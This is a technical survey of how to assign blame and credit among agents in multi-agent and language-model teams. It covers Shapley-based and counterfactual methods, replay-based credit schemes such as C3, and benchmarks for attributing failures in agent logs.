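β_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · (Δ_{S with i} − Δ_S)

Here n is the number of agents, S is any group without agent i, and Δ_S is the gain that group could make. If the writer joins first, it adds 0.54. If it joins second, it adds 0.74 − 0.64 = 0.10. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.32. The calculator's is 0.42, and the two add up to 0.74.

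The Shapley value can also divide a single failure among agents. If a drafter makes an error and a reviewer misses it, correcting either agent would save the run. Whichever agent is corrected first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two possible orders. If two agents each make a fatal error, the first to be corrected gets 0 and the second gets 1, so each again averages 0.5. The scores now correctly sum to 1 in both cases, but they no longer show that the first failure needs one correction and the second needs two.

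The Shapley value doesn't solve the problem of defaults either. In the failed run, a metric default for both agents still gives the writer 0 and the calculator 1, while an imperial default for both reverses those values. If the writer's default is imperial and the calculator's is metric, both get 0, because replacing both choices produces another mismatch.

Using each agent's best choice as the standard gives 0.5 each, but the standard is demanding. The writer's best choice was imperial only because the calculator was going to assume imperial, which the writer had no way to know.

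### Properties of a blame score

Triantafyllou and colleagues define these properties:

- **Validity:** the total blame is no more than the team's inefficiency.
- **Efficiency:** the total blame equals the inefficiency.
- **Rationality:** no group of agents gets more blame than it could have gained by changing its policies.
- **Symmetry:** agents that contribute equally to the inefficiency get equal blame.
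- **Invariance:** an agent that never changes what any group could gain gets no blame.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** an agent whose contributions to every group's gain are at least as large gets at least as much blame.
- **Performance monotonicity:** an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that is at least as good for the team, if the others don't change.

"On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" compares five methods, including marginal contribution and the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index works like the Shapley value but gives every group of teammates equal weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as the rationality rule allows. Average participation, the paper's own proposal, splits each group's gain equally among the members that can affect some group's gain, then averages over all groups.

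| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| Rationality | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Invariance | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
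| Performance monotonicity | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

The Shapley value is the only method that has efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity together. But Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each choose X, Y or Z:

| | Agent 2: X | Agent 2: Y | Agent 2: Z |
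|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: X** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1: Y** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1: Z** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose X and the reward is 0. Either one could raise it to 2 alone, so symmetry and efficiency require a blame of 1 each. If agent 1 switches to Y, the reward rises to 0.9 and agent 2 can no longer change it. Invariance then requires agent 2's blame to be 0, and efficiency requires agent 1 to take the whole remaining loss of 1.1. Agent 1's blame therefore rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its switch increased the team's reward.

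This matters to a developer who compares an agent's blame before and after editing its prompt, because a good edit can raise the agent's Shapley value. In this game, the agent's marginal contribution would fall from 2 to 1.1, but in the first case the agents' marginal contributions add up to a total blame of 4 for an inefficiency of 2.

### When several agents must change together

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the methods on a team of four agents who all kept choosing the wrong one of two actions. They varied how many agents had to switch before the reward improved. The design implies the following totals, as percentages of the inefficiency.

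| Fewest agents who must switch | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 125% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 75% | 13% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

Like difference rewards, marginal contribution assigns no blame when no agent can fix the problem alone. Average participation always assigns some, but the amount shrinks as the need for coordination grows.

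In practice, a developer has to estimate the agents' policies from a limited number of runs. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose Blackstone consistency, named after the jurist William Blackstone's principle that letting ten guilty people escape is better than punishing one innocent person. It requires that an agent never get more blame because the developer is uncertain about the policies. To guarantee this, they give each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would produce.

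Suppose the developer's estimates of how often each agent in the unit-mismatch team uses metric may be off by up to 10 percentage points. Assigning each agent its lowest plausible Shapley value gives the writer 0.20 and the calculator 0.32, which leaves 0.22 of the 0.74 unassigned. In the experiments, plugging in the estimated policies directly typically over-blamed agents, more so when the estimates were less accurate.

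### How the training signals measure up

The training signals do poorly by these standards. The table applies four of the properties to scores for a single run.

| Signal | Efficiency | Symmetry | Invariance | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team's advantage, given to every agent | no | yes | no | no |
| Difference reward | no | depends on the defaults | yes | yes |
| COMA's advantage | no | no | yes | no |
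| COSAC's sequential credit | yes, relative to the team's usual result | no | yes | no |
| Values from an additive decomposition | no | no | no | no |

Difference rewards have performance monotonicity because they are factored. The other signals violate it when a bad habit gets stronger. If the writer used metric in every run instead of 90% of them, the team's success rate would fall from 26% to 20%, but the writer's COMA score in the failed run would improve from −0.1 to 0 and its sequential credit from −0.06 to 0.

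An additive decomposition fails invariance because it gives every agent a share of the average result, even an agent that has no effect.

### Finding the actions that caused a failure

For particular failures, the same researchers turned to actual causality, the study of which events caused a specific outcome. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) begins with the but-for test from law. Under this test, a set of actions caused an outcome if changing all of them would have prevented it and changing only some of them would not have.

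This test separates the two failures that the Shapley value treats alike. The drafter's error and the missed review are each a separate cause, while the two fatal errors together form a single cause. A measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern gives each agent the largest share it has in any cause, and these degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. The drafter and the reviewer therefore get 1 each, and the two agents with fatal errors get 1/2 each.

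The but-for test has a problem when agents react to events. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Undoing the first action wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second chance. Under the test, the cause is therefore the poisoning together with the later decision not to poison.

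A well-known alternative by Halpern and Judea Pearl lets an investigator keep some actions as they actually happened while changing others. This solves the first puzzle but creates another. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

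Triantafyllou and colleagues count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. If the agent's information would have been different, they treat the action as a background condition. They also require the cause and its background, taken together, to be as small as possible. Under this definition, the assassin's first poisoning is the cause in the first story, and only the assassin's action is a cause in the second. Editing an early message in a trace while leaving the replies to it unchanged repeats the bodyguard mistake.

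They tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents and bid cards for prizes. For each of five hand sizes, they used 50 games that the agents failed to win. When they corrected the older definitions, the largest total shift in the agents' responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula. The shift in a typical game may be much smaller.

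One five-round draw had 19 combinations of cause, replacement and background. Which of the two agents got the larger share of responsibility depended on how the formula weighted these combinations, so the result is worrying for anyone who wants to blame a single agent.

The experiments used exhaustive search and assumed full knowledge of the agents' policies and of the random events in the game. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look for the causes by sampling promising alternatives.

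### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent can change the outcome by changing what its teammates do. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient got worse after treatment C and would have recovered if the AI had suggested E. Treatment E may be better for the patient, or suggesting it may only have led the clinician to override the AI.

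To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, they keep all of the AI's actions unchanged but have the clinician act as if the AI had suggested E and everything had followed from that. Any change in the outcome must then come from the clinician's different behaviour. In their simulations, other agents' behaviour often accounted for much of an action's effect.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, split the total effect of an action into a part that occurs through later agents' actions and a part that occurs through the state of the environment. They use the Shapley value to divide the first part among the agents. In one simulated case where treatment failed, overriding the AI's decision at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. Later decisions by the AI and the clinician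 accounted for 45.6% of this effect, and changes in the patient's condition accounted for 54.4%.

Blaming the agent at step 10 for all of the 0.82 would hide that almost half of it depends on how others respond. But these percentages describe one scenario in a simulator. They also rely on an assumption about how random events would have turned out under a different action, and other assumptions can fit the same data but give different answers.

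### Skill and luck

An agent can also fail because of bad luck. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, illustrate this with a single agent that first chooses between two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss determines the reward whatever the agent does. An agent that acts at random has an expected reward of 0.5 on either branch, so the usual advantage of its first action is 0 either way.

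One method treats each action in a run as a player in a Shapley calculation. It replaces some actions with draws from a baseline policy and keeps the run's recorded random events wherever the situation and action haven't changed. In a two-step example, when the agent succeeds on the skill branch, its first action gets a credit of 0.125 and its last gets 0.375, while on the luck branch both actions get 0 on average.

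That average covers wins and losses. The simulation tosses the coin again whenever the action before it changes, so each action on the luck branch gets a credit of about 0.19 in a single winning run and about −0.19 in a losing one. Someone judging one unlucky run would therefore blame actions that made no difference.

The baseline policy is also a choice. Li and colleagues list random behaviour, a fixed reference policy and the agent's own policy as possible baselines, and use the last in training. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, an agent that always makes the same mistake gets no blame, as with COMA.

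### Separate rules for success and failure

Yang and colleagues' framework for language-model teams uses the Shapley value only after a success. To see how the team does without some agents, it replays the trace up to the first turn of a removed agent. The remaining agents then write their messages again, while the removed agents either do nothing or are replaced by a fixed reference model.

Their equations require the agents' credits to add up to the system's score, but the credits do so only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins scores 0. If the stand-ins would have scored 0.4 and the real team scored 1, the credits add up to 0.6.

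A language model then labels each message +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it moved in the same direction as its agent's overall contribution. Yang and colleagues claim that the message scores add up to the agent's credit, but they don't always. If an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, +1 and −1, the messages get scores of 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to 0.2.

After a failure, the system's score is 0, so the framework has no reward to divide and looks for the first error instead. In the drafter-reviewer case, that would be the drafter's. One argument for treating failures differently from successes is that an early error can corrupt everything after it, while a success needs many steps to go right. But the Shapley value can also divide the loss relative to a better outcome, and it would assign half of that loss to the reviewer. The framework is only conceptual,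 so there is no evidence yet for either rule.

### What blame should track

Most of these measures blame an agent for the difference it made to the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that this approach gives clear and practical guidance when the alternative outcomes can be estimated. It also works when nobody wrote a rule, as in the unit-mismatch team, and it keeps developers from spending time on violations that had no effect.

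They acknowledge a standard objection, using an example with two drivers. One runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by doing anything else. The other drives legally but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A measure based only on outcomes blames the driver who obeyed the law more.

Someone who judges agents by their instructions would blame the driver who ran the stop sign. The best argument for this view is that agents can't coordinate unless they can rely on each other to follow the rules. A developer can also check a trace against the agents' prompts without estimating what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. But if the calculator's prompt says to treat every length as feet, the calculator followed its instructions, and whoever wrote the prompt is to blame.

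What an agent could have known may also matter. Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame for this reason, and make blame depend on what the agent believed about the causes. An agent can act only on the information it has, so penalising it for a fact it never received won't teach it anything useful. The weakness of this measure is that an agent may be ignorant because it failed to ask.

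For a developer repairing a team, the best place to start is the difference an agent made, because it rules out repairs that wouldn't have helped. But it doesn't distinguish between the writer and the calculator, and neither do the rules. What each agent knew is more informative. The writer couldn't see what the calculator would assume, but it knew its units and left them out. The calculator could see that "3" had no unit and guessed. The writer could have stated the unit, and the calculator could have asked for it. The two-by-two table includes neither option, so scores computed from it can't be used to blame an agent for not taking one.

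## Counterfactual credit in teams of language-model agents

In the two-by-two table, the writer had only two actions, metric or imperial. A language model has many more because its action is a whole message, such as "3", "3 m" or a paragraph about the beam. Credit methods for teams of language models still compare what an agent did with what it might have done, but they have to compute that comparison differently.

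### When an action is a whole message

COMA's baseline sums the values of all the actions an agent could take, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible messages of ten tokens, which is too many for a program to list. It can instead sample messages by giving the model the same context repeatedly. Likely messages appear more often in the sample, so a plain average of the sampled messages' values replaces COMA's weighted sum.

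Language-model agents also tend to act in turn and read each other's messages. If the comparison changes one agent's message but keeps its teammates' actions fixed, as COMA does, later agents' replies will still answer the original message. The comparison therefore has to let later agents respond to the change, as COSAC's does.

The biggest change is that a program can often restart the team from text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, point out that older methods predict what would have happened because returning to an earlier moment in a physical environment requires resetting it. They argue that developers of language-model teams adopted prediction without having the same reason for it. If the agents communicate only through text and the trace records all of it, a program can restore the team to any decision point, change one message and run the rest again.

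### How C3 scores a message

Chen and colleagues call their method C3. It treats a run as a sequence of decision points, at each of which one agent reads its context and writes one message. To score the messages, a program does the following:

1. It runs the team and records the trace, including what each agent read.
2. At a decision point, it has the agent write several alternative messages from the same context.
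3. It restores the trace up to that point, inserts one alternative, lets the later agents finish the run and records the team reward. It does this several times for each alternative and averages the results.
4. From each alternative's average, it subtracts the average of the other alternatives.

Suppose a planner writes four plans, and the program continues each one four times. The team succeeds 4, 3, 1 and 0 times, so the plans average 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The first plan's score is 1 − (0.75 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The others score 0.33, −0.33 and −0.67.

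The program leaves a plan's own result out of the average it subtracts, because a good result would raise that average and lower the plan's score. If the average included all four plans, the first plan would score only 0.5.

The other alternatives are independent draws from the agent's policy, so their average result equals, in expectation, the value of the situation before the agent wrote anything. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the advantage and requires no learned model. The proof requires the program to fix the number of continuations in advance. If the program stopped early on alternatives that began badly, for example, their averages could be too low.

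In the failed run of the unit-mismatch team, C3's scores would converge to −0.06 for the writer and −0.2 for the calculator. These are the same as COSAC's sequential credits because both methods estimate the same quantity. COSAC predicts the averages with a fitted model, while C3 measures them by running the team.

Now suppose the writer states its unit in 1% of its messages, and the calculator always follows a stated unit. If the program samples "3 m" once and "3" three times, "3 m" scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and each "3" scores 0.2 − (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = −0.27. These scores reward stating the unit, a repair that the two-by-two table couldn't include. But only about 4% of groups of four messages would contain a stated unit. If the writer never states one, C3 can't reveal that it should, because it compares an agent's message only with others that the same agent would write.

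### When a replay is exact

C3's scores are unbiased only if restoring the trace restores everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues count the trace as the state at a decision point if, for any message the program inserts, the rest of the run has the same probabilities as it would if the program had restored the whole system. The only remaining error then comes from sampling a limited number of continuations.

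Chen and colleagues sort systems into three types. In a recorded system, the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, memory contents and routing decisions, and the program restores all of it. In a resampled system, some component is random, and the program draws a new value for it from the same distribution, which makes the scores noisier but not biased. In a system with hidden state, something that affects the outcome is neither recorded nor resampled, and the guarantee fails. For example, an agent may have deleted a row from a database, and restoring the text won't bring the row back. They advise assuming that a system has hidden state unless its developers can show otherwise.

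The condition was easy to meet in their experiments because the agents solved maths problems without tools, and each prompt was a fixed template containing the question and earlier messages. For other teams, they recommend logging the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, saving persistent memory in the trace, and recording every routing decision.

This would be harder with a deployed team of research agents. The log contains the results of the searches the agents made, but a different message may lead to a new search, and the web may have changed since the original run. Even giving a model the same text again can produce slightly different results, an error that other researchers have measured.

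### How noisy the scores are

Suppose the program samples n alternatives at a decision point and continues each one c times, so the point uses B = nc continuations. If σ² is the variance of the team reward after a given message, the variance of a score is

σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c) = σ²n² / (B(n − 1))

The two terms on the left are the noise in the alternative's own average and the noise in the average of the others. The formula has no term for the number of agents.

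Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six teams with 2 to 10 decision points, and the observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times the predicted noise. In their two-agent team, σ² was about 0.09. With four alternatives and four continuations each, a score therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so a single score of −0.1 could easily be noise.

For a fixed number of continuations, noise is lowest with two alternatives. But two alternatives allow only one comparison, so the formula alone can't determine the best number to sample.

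Larger teams still need more computation, because every decision point needs its own continuations. If the program spreads eight alternatives over five or more points, some points get fewer than two and have nothing to compare. Scoring every message in a ten-agent chain, with four alternatives at each point and four continuations of each alternative, takes 40 alternative messages and 720 messages from later agents, or 760 in total.

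### Why the first message in a long chain is hard to rank

A useful score should rank alternatives in the same order if the program measures them again. To test this, Chen and colleagues split each alternative's four continuations into two pairs and ranked the alternatives separately with each pair. They computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

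They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, without further training, and ran 500 groups of four alternatives at each team's first decision point. They left out groups in which either half gave every alternative the same score. In the table, the signal is the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and the noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

| Team | Decision points | Reliability | Signal | Noise |
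|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

Each half uses only two continuations, so its noise is twice the value shown. The expected reliability is therefore signal / (signal + 2 × noise), which is 0.63 for the two-agent chain and 0.03 for the ten-agent chain. Both values are close to what Chen and colleagues observed.

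Expected reliability fell from the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain mostly because the signal shrank by a factor of about 26. The noise also roughly doubled, but that alone would have lowered expected reliability only from 0.63 to 0.44. The smaller signal alone would have lowered it to 0.06.

The ten-agent chain starts with a Reader, which restates the maths problem. The later agents also see the original problem, so the Reader's wording makes little difference to the result. C3 therefore has almost nothing to rank, and a reliability near zero doesn't mean that it is malfunctioning. Reaching the two-agent chain's reliability would take roughly 110 continuations per alternative in each half instead of two.

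These comparisons mix the length of a chain with the job of its first agent, which was a Reasoner in some teams and a Planner or Reader in others. The two-agent and three-agent chains start with the same Reasoner, and adding a Verifier at the end cut the signal from 0.077 to 0.014, perhaps because the Verifier can correct errors that a poor plan would otherwise cause. The figures are also averages over many questions, and a Reader that drops a number from one problem may still have caused the team to get it wrong.

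### Running the alternatives against predicting them

A critic uses less compute during scoring because it doesn't need to run the later agents. Chen and colleagues trained one on 400 decision points from the two-agent chain, each with four alternatives and four continuations. They then had it rank the alternatives at 100 new decision points.

For reference, the alternatives at the new points were ranked by the results of 16 fresh continuations each. C3, using its own four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 was close to the highest agreement that the reference's noise allows.

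The reference is the same kind of measurement as C3, but with more continuations, so their agreement isn't surprising. The critic's result is more informative. Training it on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap, but it was a small model that read at most 1,024 tokens, and a larger one might do better.

### Training a team with C3

Chen and colleagues also trained the two-agent chain, in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the graded solution. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. Each method could use eight complete attempts per question. For C3, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor wrote four solutions for each plan.

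With messages limited to 512 tokens, the C3 team solved an average of 82.8% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 over five training runs. MAGRPO solved 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. The 95% confidence interval for C3's lead over MAGRPO was 7.5 to 9.1 points. On three other maths tests, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were not statistically significant.

The gain on MATH500 was much smaller when messages could be 2,048 tokens long. The untrained team already solved 88.5%, and training raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO. MAGRPO became unstable late in training and fell to 1.9%, although a version saved earlier solved 89.0%. Some of the large gain under the 512-token limit may therefore have come from learning to finish within that limit. The 2,048-token results come from one trained model per method.

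C3 used fewer tokens in training than MAPPO, 120 million compared with 192 million in the longer setting, because the four solutions to each plan share that plan. Two plans and eight solutions make 10 messages, while eight separate runs, each with its own plan and solution, need 16.

### Scoring an agent by removing it

Li and colleagues use counterfactual credit policy optimization (CCPO) for their thinker and solver. It subtracts the result the solver gets without the thinker, and it takes less compute than C3.

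The solver's answer without the thinker doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote, so subtracting that answer's reward leaves the average training update unchanged, as with COMA's baseline. The same comparison doesn't work for the solver, because a team without a solver gives no answer. CCPO instead scores the solver on a mix of the team's result and the result the solver gets alone, with more weight on the team's result when the thinker has helped in the past.

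CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500 for all four base models that Li and colleagues trained with their main algorithm. Results on other tests were mixed. With one model, accuracy on a smaller competition test was 45% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. Li and colleagues trained each team only once and advise caution about small differences.

Their paper also tests a second signal, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent rated higher than in its other attempts at the same question gets a slightly higher reward if the team succeeds and a slightly lower one if it fails. This makes sense if the ratings measure an agent's influence. But if they measure the quality of its work, an agent that did better work gets a larger penalty when the team fails.

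### What removal measures

Chen and colleagues proved that removing an agent answers a different question from replacing its message. Let Q be the average reward after the agent's actual message, V the average reward over the messages it usually writes, and R₀ the average reward without the agent. The removal score splits into two parts:

Q − R₀ = (Q − V) + (V − R₀)

The first part is the advantage that C3 estimates. The second part is the value of having the agent in the team at all, which doesn't depend on the message the agent wrote.

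Suppose the solver succeeds 60% of the time alone, and the thinker writes each of three hints equally often. With a hint, the solver succeeds 50% of the time on average.

| Thinker's hint | Success rate | C3's expected score | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint A | 80% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Hint B | 50% | 0 | −0.1 |
| Hint C | 20% | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Both scores rank the hints in the same order, so both can train the thinker. But the removal scores are all 0.1 lower. This offset can vary between decision points, so it can change which agent looks worse when a developer compares two.

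The offset arises because the solver's prompt changes when the thinker is missing. If the prompt normally includes the thinker's message word for word, the solver would almost never otherwise see a prompt with an empty space in its place. Chen and colleagues measure this change with total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They prove that the distance between the prompts with and without the agent is at least 1 minus the probability that the agent would have written an empty message. This lower bound is close to 1 in their teams.

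The offset in the score is at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest expected rewards over the prompts the later agent might read. It can be zero if the later agent does equally well with both kinds of prompt. The offset is a difference between two true averages, not a sampling error, so running the team more times doesn't reduce it.

To measure the offset in practice, Chen and colleagues removed the Reasoner from the three-agent chain on 150 maths questions. They looked most closely at 52 questions where the Reasoner strongly influenced the final answer and its alternative messages had different success rates. The offset averaged +0.02, but its absolute value averaged 0.20. Some of that 0.20 is sampling noise, which would make the average absolute value positive even if every true offset were zero.

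For diagnosis, the offset can be the more useful part of the score. Chen and colleagues call it a bias, which is accurate when the goal is to measure how good a particular message was. If the thinker gives the same misleading hint every time and cuts the solver's success rate from 60% to 20%, C3 scores every hint 0, while removal gives −0.4. Removal can detect a consistent mistake that C3 misses, although its score doesn't show whether the developer should remove the thinker or rewrite its prompt.

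### Credit for planners and workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies removal to teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that use tools. Its method, SHARP, combines a shared reward for a correct final answer, a reward for valid tool calls and a credit for each agent. The paper describes the credit as based on the Shapley value, but the method doesn't average over groups of agents. A worker's credit is the reward of the full run minus the reward of the run with that worker masked out, leaving the other agents and their interactions unchanged. The work of another worker that used the masked worker's findings might still reflect them, so masking carries the same risk as Wolpert and Tumer's clamping.

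The planner's credit is a constant times an average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner can therefore never get negative credit, even if all its workers failed because it gave them the wrong subtasks. This may be harmless in training, because the planner also gets the shared reward, but it would be a poor way to assign blame.

On four question-answering benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.6%, compared with 30.8% for the next best method for training a team. On MuSiQue, one of the four, accuracy was 47.0% with neither form of credit, 47.6% with credit only for planners, 48.0% with credit only for workers, and 50.8% with both.

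Under SHARP, 4.4% of workers had negative credit and 13% had positive credit. The other 83% or so had zero credit, either because they contributed nothing or because another worker had found the same thing. Under an earlier training method, 5.5% of workers had negative credit.

C3, CCPO and SHARP are training methods. All three papers claim that better credit produces better teams, but none claims that its scores can diagnose failures in a deployed system. Better training is also weak evidence that the scores assign blame correctly because, as with COMA's baseline, training doesn't determine their zero point.

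### Removing one agent or every combination

Two studies remove agents to analyse a finished team instead of training it. *Agent That Matters* (2026) studied MetaGPT, a system whose agents take roles in a software company, on two sets of programming tasks. It compared leave-one-out, which removes one agent at a time, with the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index. In teams with a hierarchy, leave-one-out was a reliable proxy for the other two. The product manager was a veto player, meaning the team couldn't succeed without it, while the quality-assurance engineer had little effect or made the team's results worse.

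A small example shows why the methods can agree. Suppose the team always fails without the product manager, succeeds 40% of the time with the product manager alone, and succeeds 80% of the time with the product manager and an engineer. Suppose also that adding a tester doesn't change the success rate.

| Agent | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
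| Engineer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tester | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rank the agents in the same order, although the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.2 for a team that succeeds 80% of the time. The rankings would differ in a team with two interchangeable engineers, who would both get 0 from leave-one-out but not from the Shapley value.

This doesn't conflict with C3's proof. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index all remove agents, which changes what the remaining agents read. Their agreement shows that testing every combination may be unnecessary for ranking agents by removal, but not that removal measures how good an agent's messages were. The product manager could score high because its messages are good, or because the other agents can't start without a message from it. A conflict would arise only if a developer used the product manager's high score to judge what it wrote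 in one failed run.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study with a nearly identical title, covering four benchmarks and four ways of connecting agents. Leave-one-out identified the key agents, and methods that test many combinations of agents cost 2.2 to 11.9 times as much. The paper defines an agent's contribution as an average over many tasks and describes its work as complementary to repairing individual runs.

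Lu and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on what replaces the agent. On PlanCraft, a benchmark based on Minecraft, removing agents concentrated the scores on a few of them in teams with an orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work. Swapping one agent's underlying model for another, while keeping its role and prompt, spread the scores much more evenly in the same teams. An orchestrator can be essential to the team even if which model fills that role makes little difference. They also scored agents by how much the team improved when they rewrote each agent's prompt, which is closer to the repair a developer would make.

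Both studies tested a shortcut in which a language model estimates how the team would have done without an agent, instead of rerunning the team without it. Both found that these estimates didn't faithfully match the results of real removal. On PlanCraft, the estimate was wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success when the team without the agent failed. More capable models weren't consistently more accurate. The shortcut used significantly more tokens than real removal in *Agent That Matters*, but on PlanCraft it used about 410,000 tokens, compared with 2.17 million for real removal.

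## Replaying failed runs to find the responsible step

A developer who wants to know why a team failed usually has one failed run and its log. The approach that takes the least compute is to give the log to a language model and ask which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step.

### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When, which compares a model's answers about which agent and step caused a failure with labels their three experts agreed on. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that, in the original results, GPT-4o named the right agent in 51% to 54% of failures but the right step in only 12.5% to 13.5%. *DCFA* notes that step accuracy fell from an average of about 15% on logs of ten steps to close to zero on logs of nearly 100.

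Part of the problem was that the logs recorded each agent's outputs but not its inputs. In at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures, developers could not reliably find the mistake from outputs alone. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* therefore introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs whose traces include every agent's input, the prompts and the system's design. The table shows how often GPT-4o found the labelled agent and step when it could search the trace and was given the task's correct result.

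| What GPT-4o had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

A random guess would find the right step roughly 4% of the time or slightly more, since *ReCast* (2026) counts an average of 25 candidate steps per run in the benchmark's two multi-agent systems. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better. The labels are also uncertain, since the annotators' first, independent step labels agreed at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

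Errors early in a run were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, the model found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. An early planning mistake may cause no visible trouble until much later.

In the last row of the table, the model first listed up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. A program then reran the system up to a suspect step, edited that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and examined the next three steps. This helped in about seven of the 220 runs. The gain may have been small partly because replay could only test steps the model already suspected.

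*Verifying the Verifiers* also lets a model run code to investigate failures, but its system, AutoTriage, judges whether the agent or the programming task was at fault instead of looking for the responsible step. Weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes. The best version could run code and tests, and its agreement with human labels was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between humans. Running code helped some models more than others.

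### High scores on planted errors

Labelling failures by hand is slow, so *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures whose faulty step is known in advance. A program replays the start of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs made this way.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested models on 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game for 30 steps. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores are much higher than those on Who&When, but a simple classifier that counted the words in one step at a time found the faulty step in all 311 runs, and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another system. The classifier never compared steps, so it couldn't have detected that one contradicted an earlier one.

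The injection also left a trace in the text game. After the error, the agent's steps contained no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, fell by at most 9.

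*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes the benchmark's single-agent runs from its tests because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". That description fits the trained models better than GPT-4.1. A saturated score on these runs may also come more from detecting traces left by the injection than from skill at debugging.

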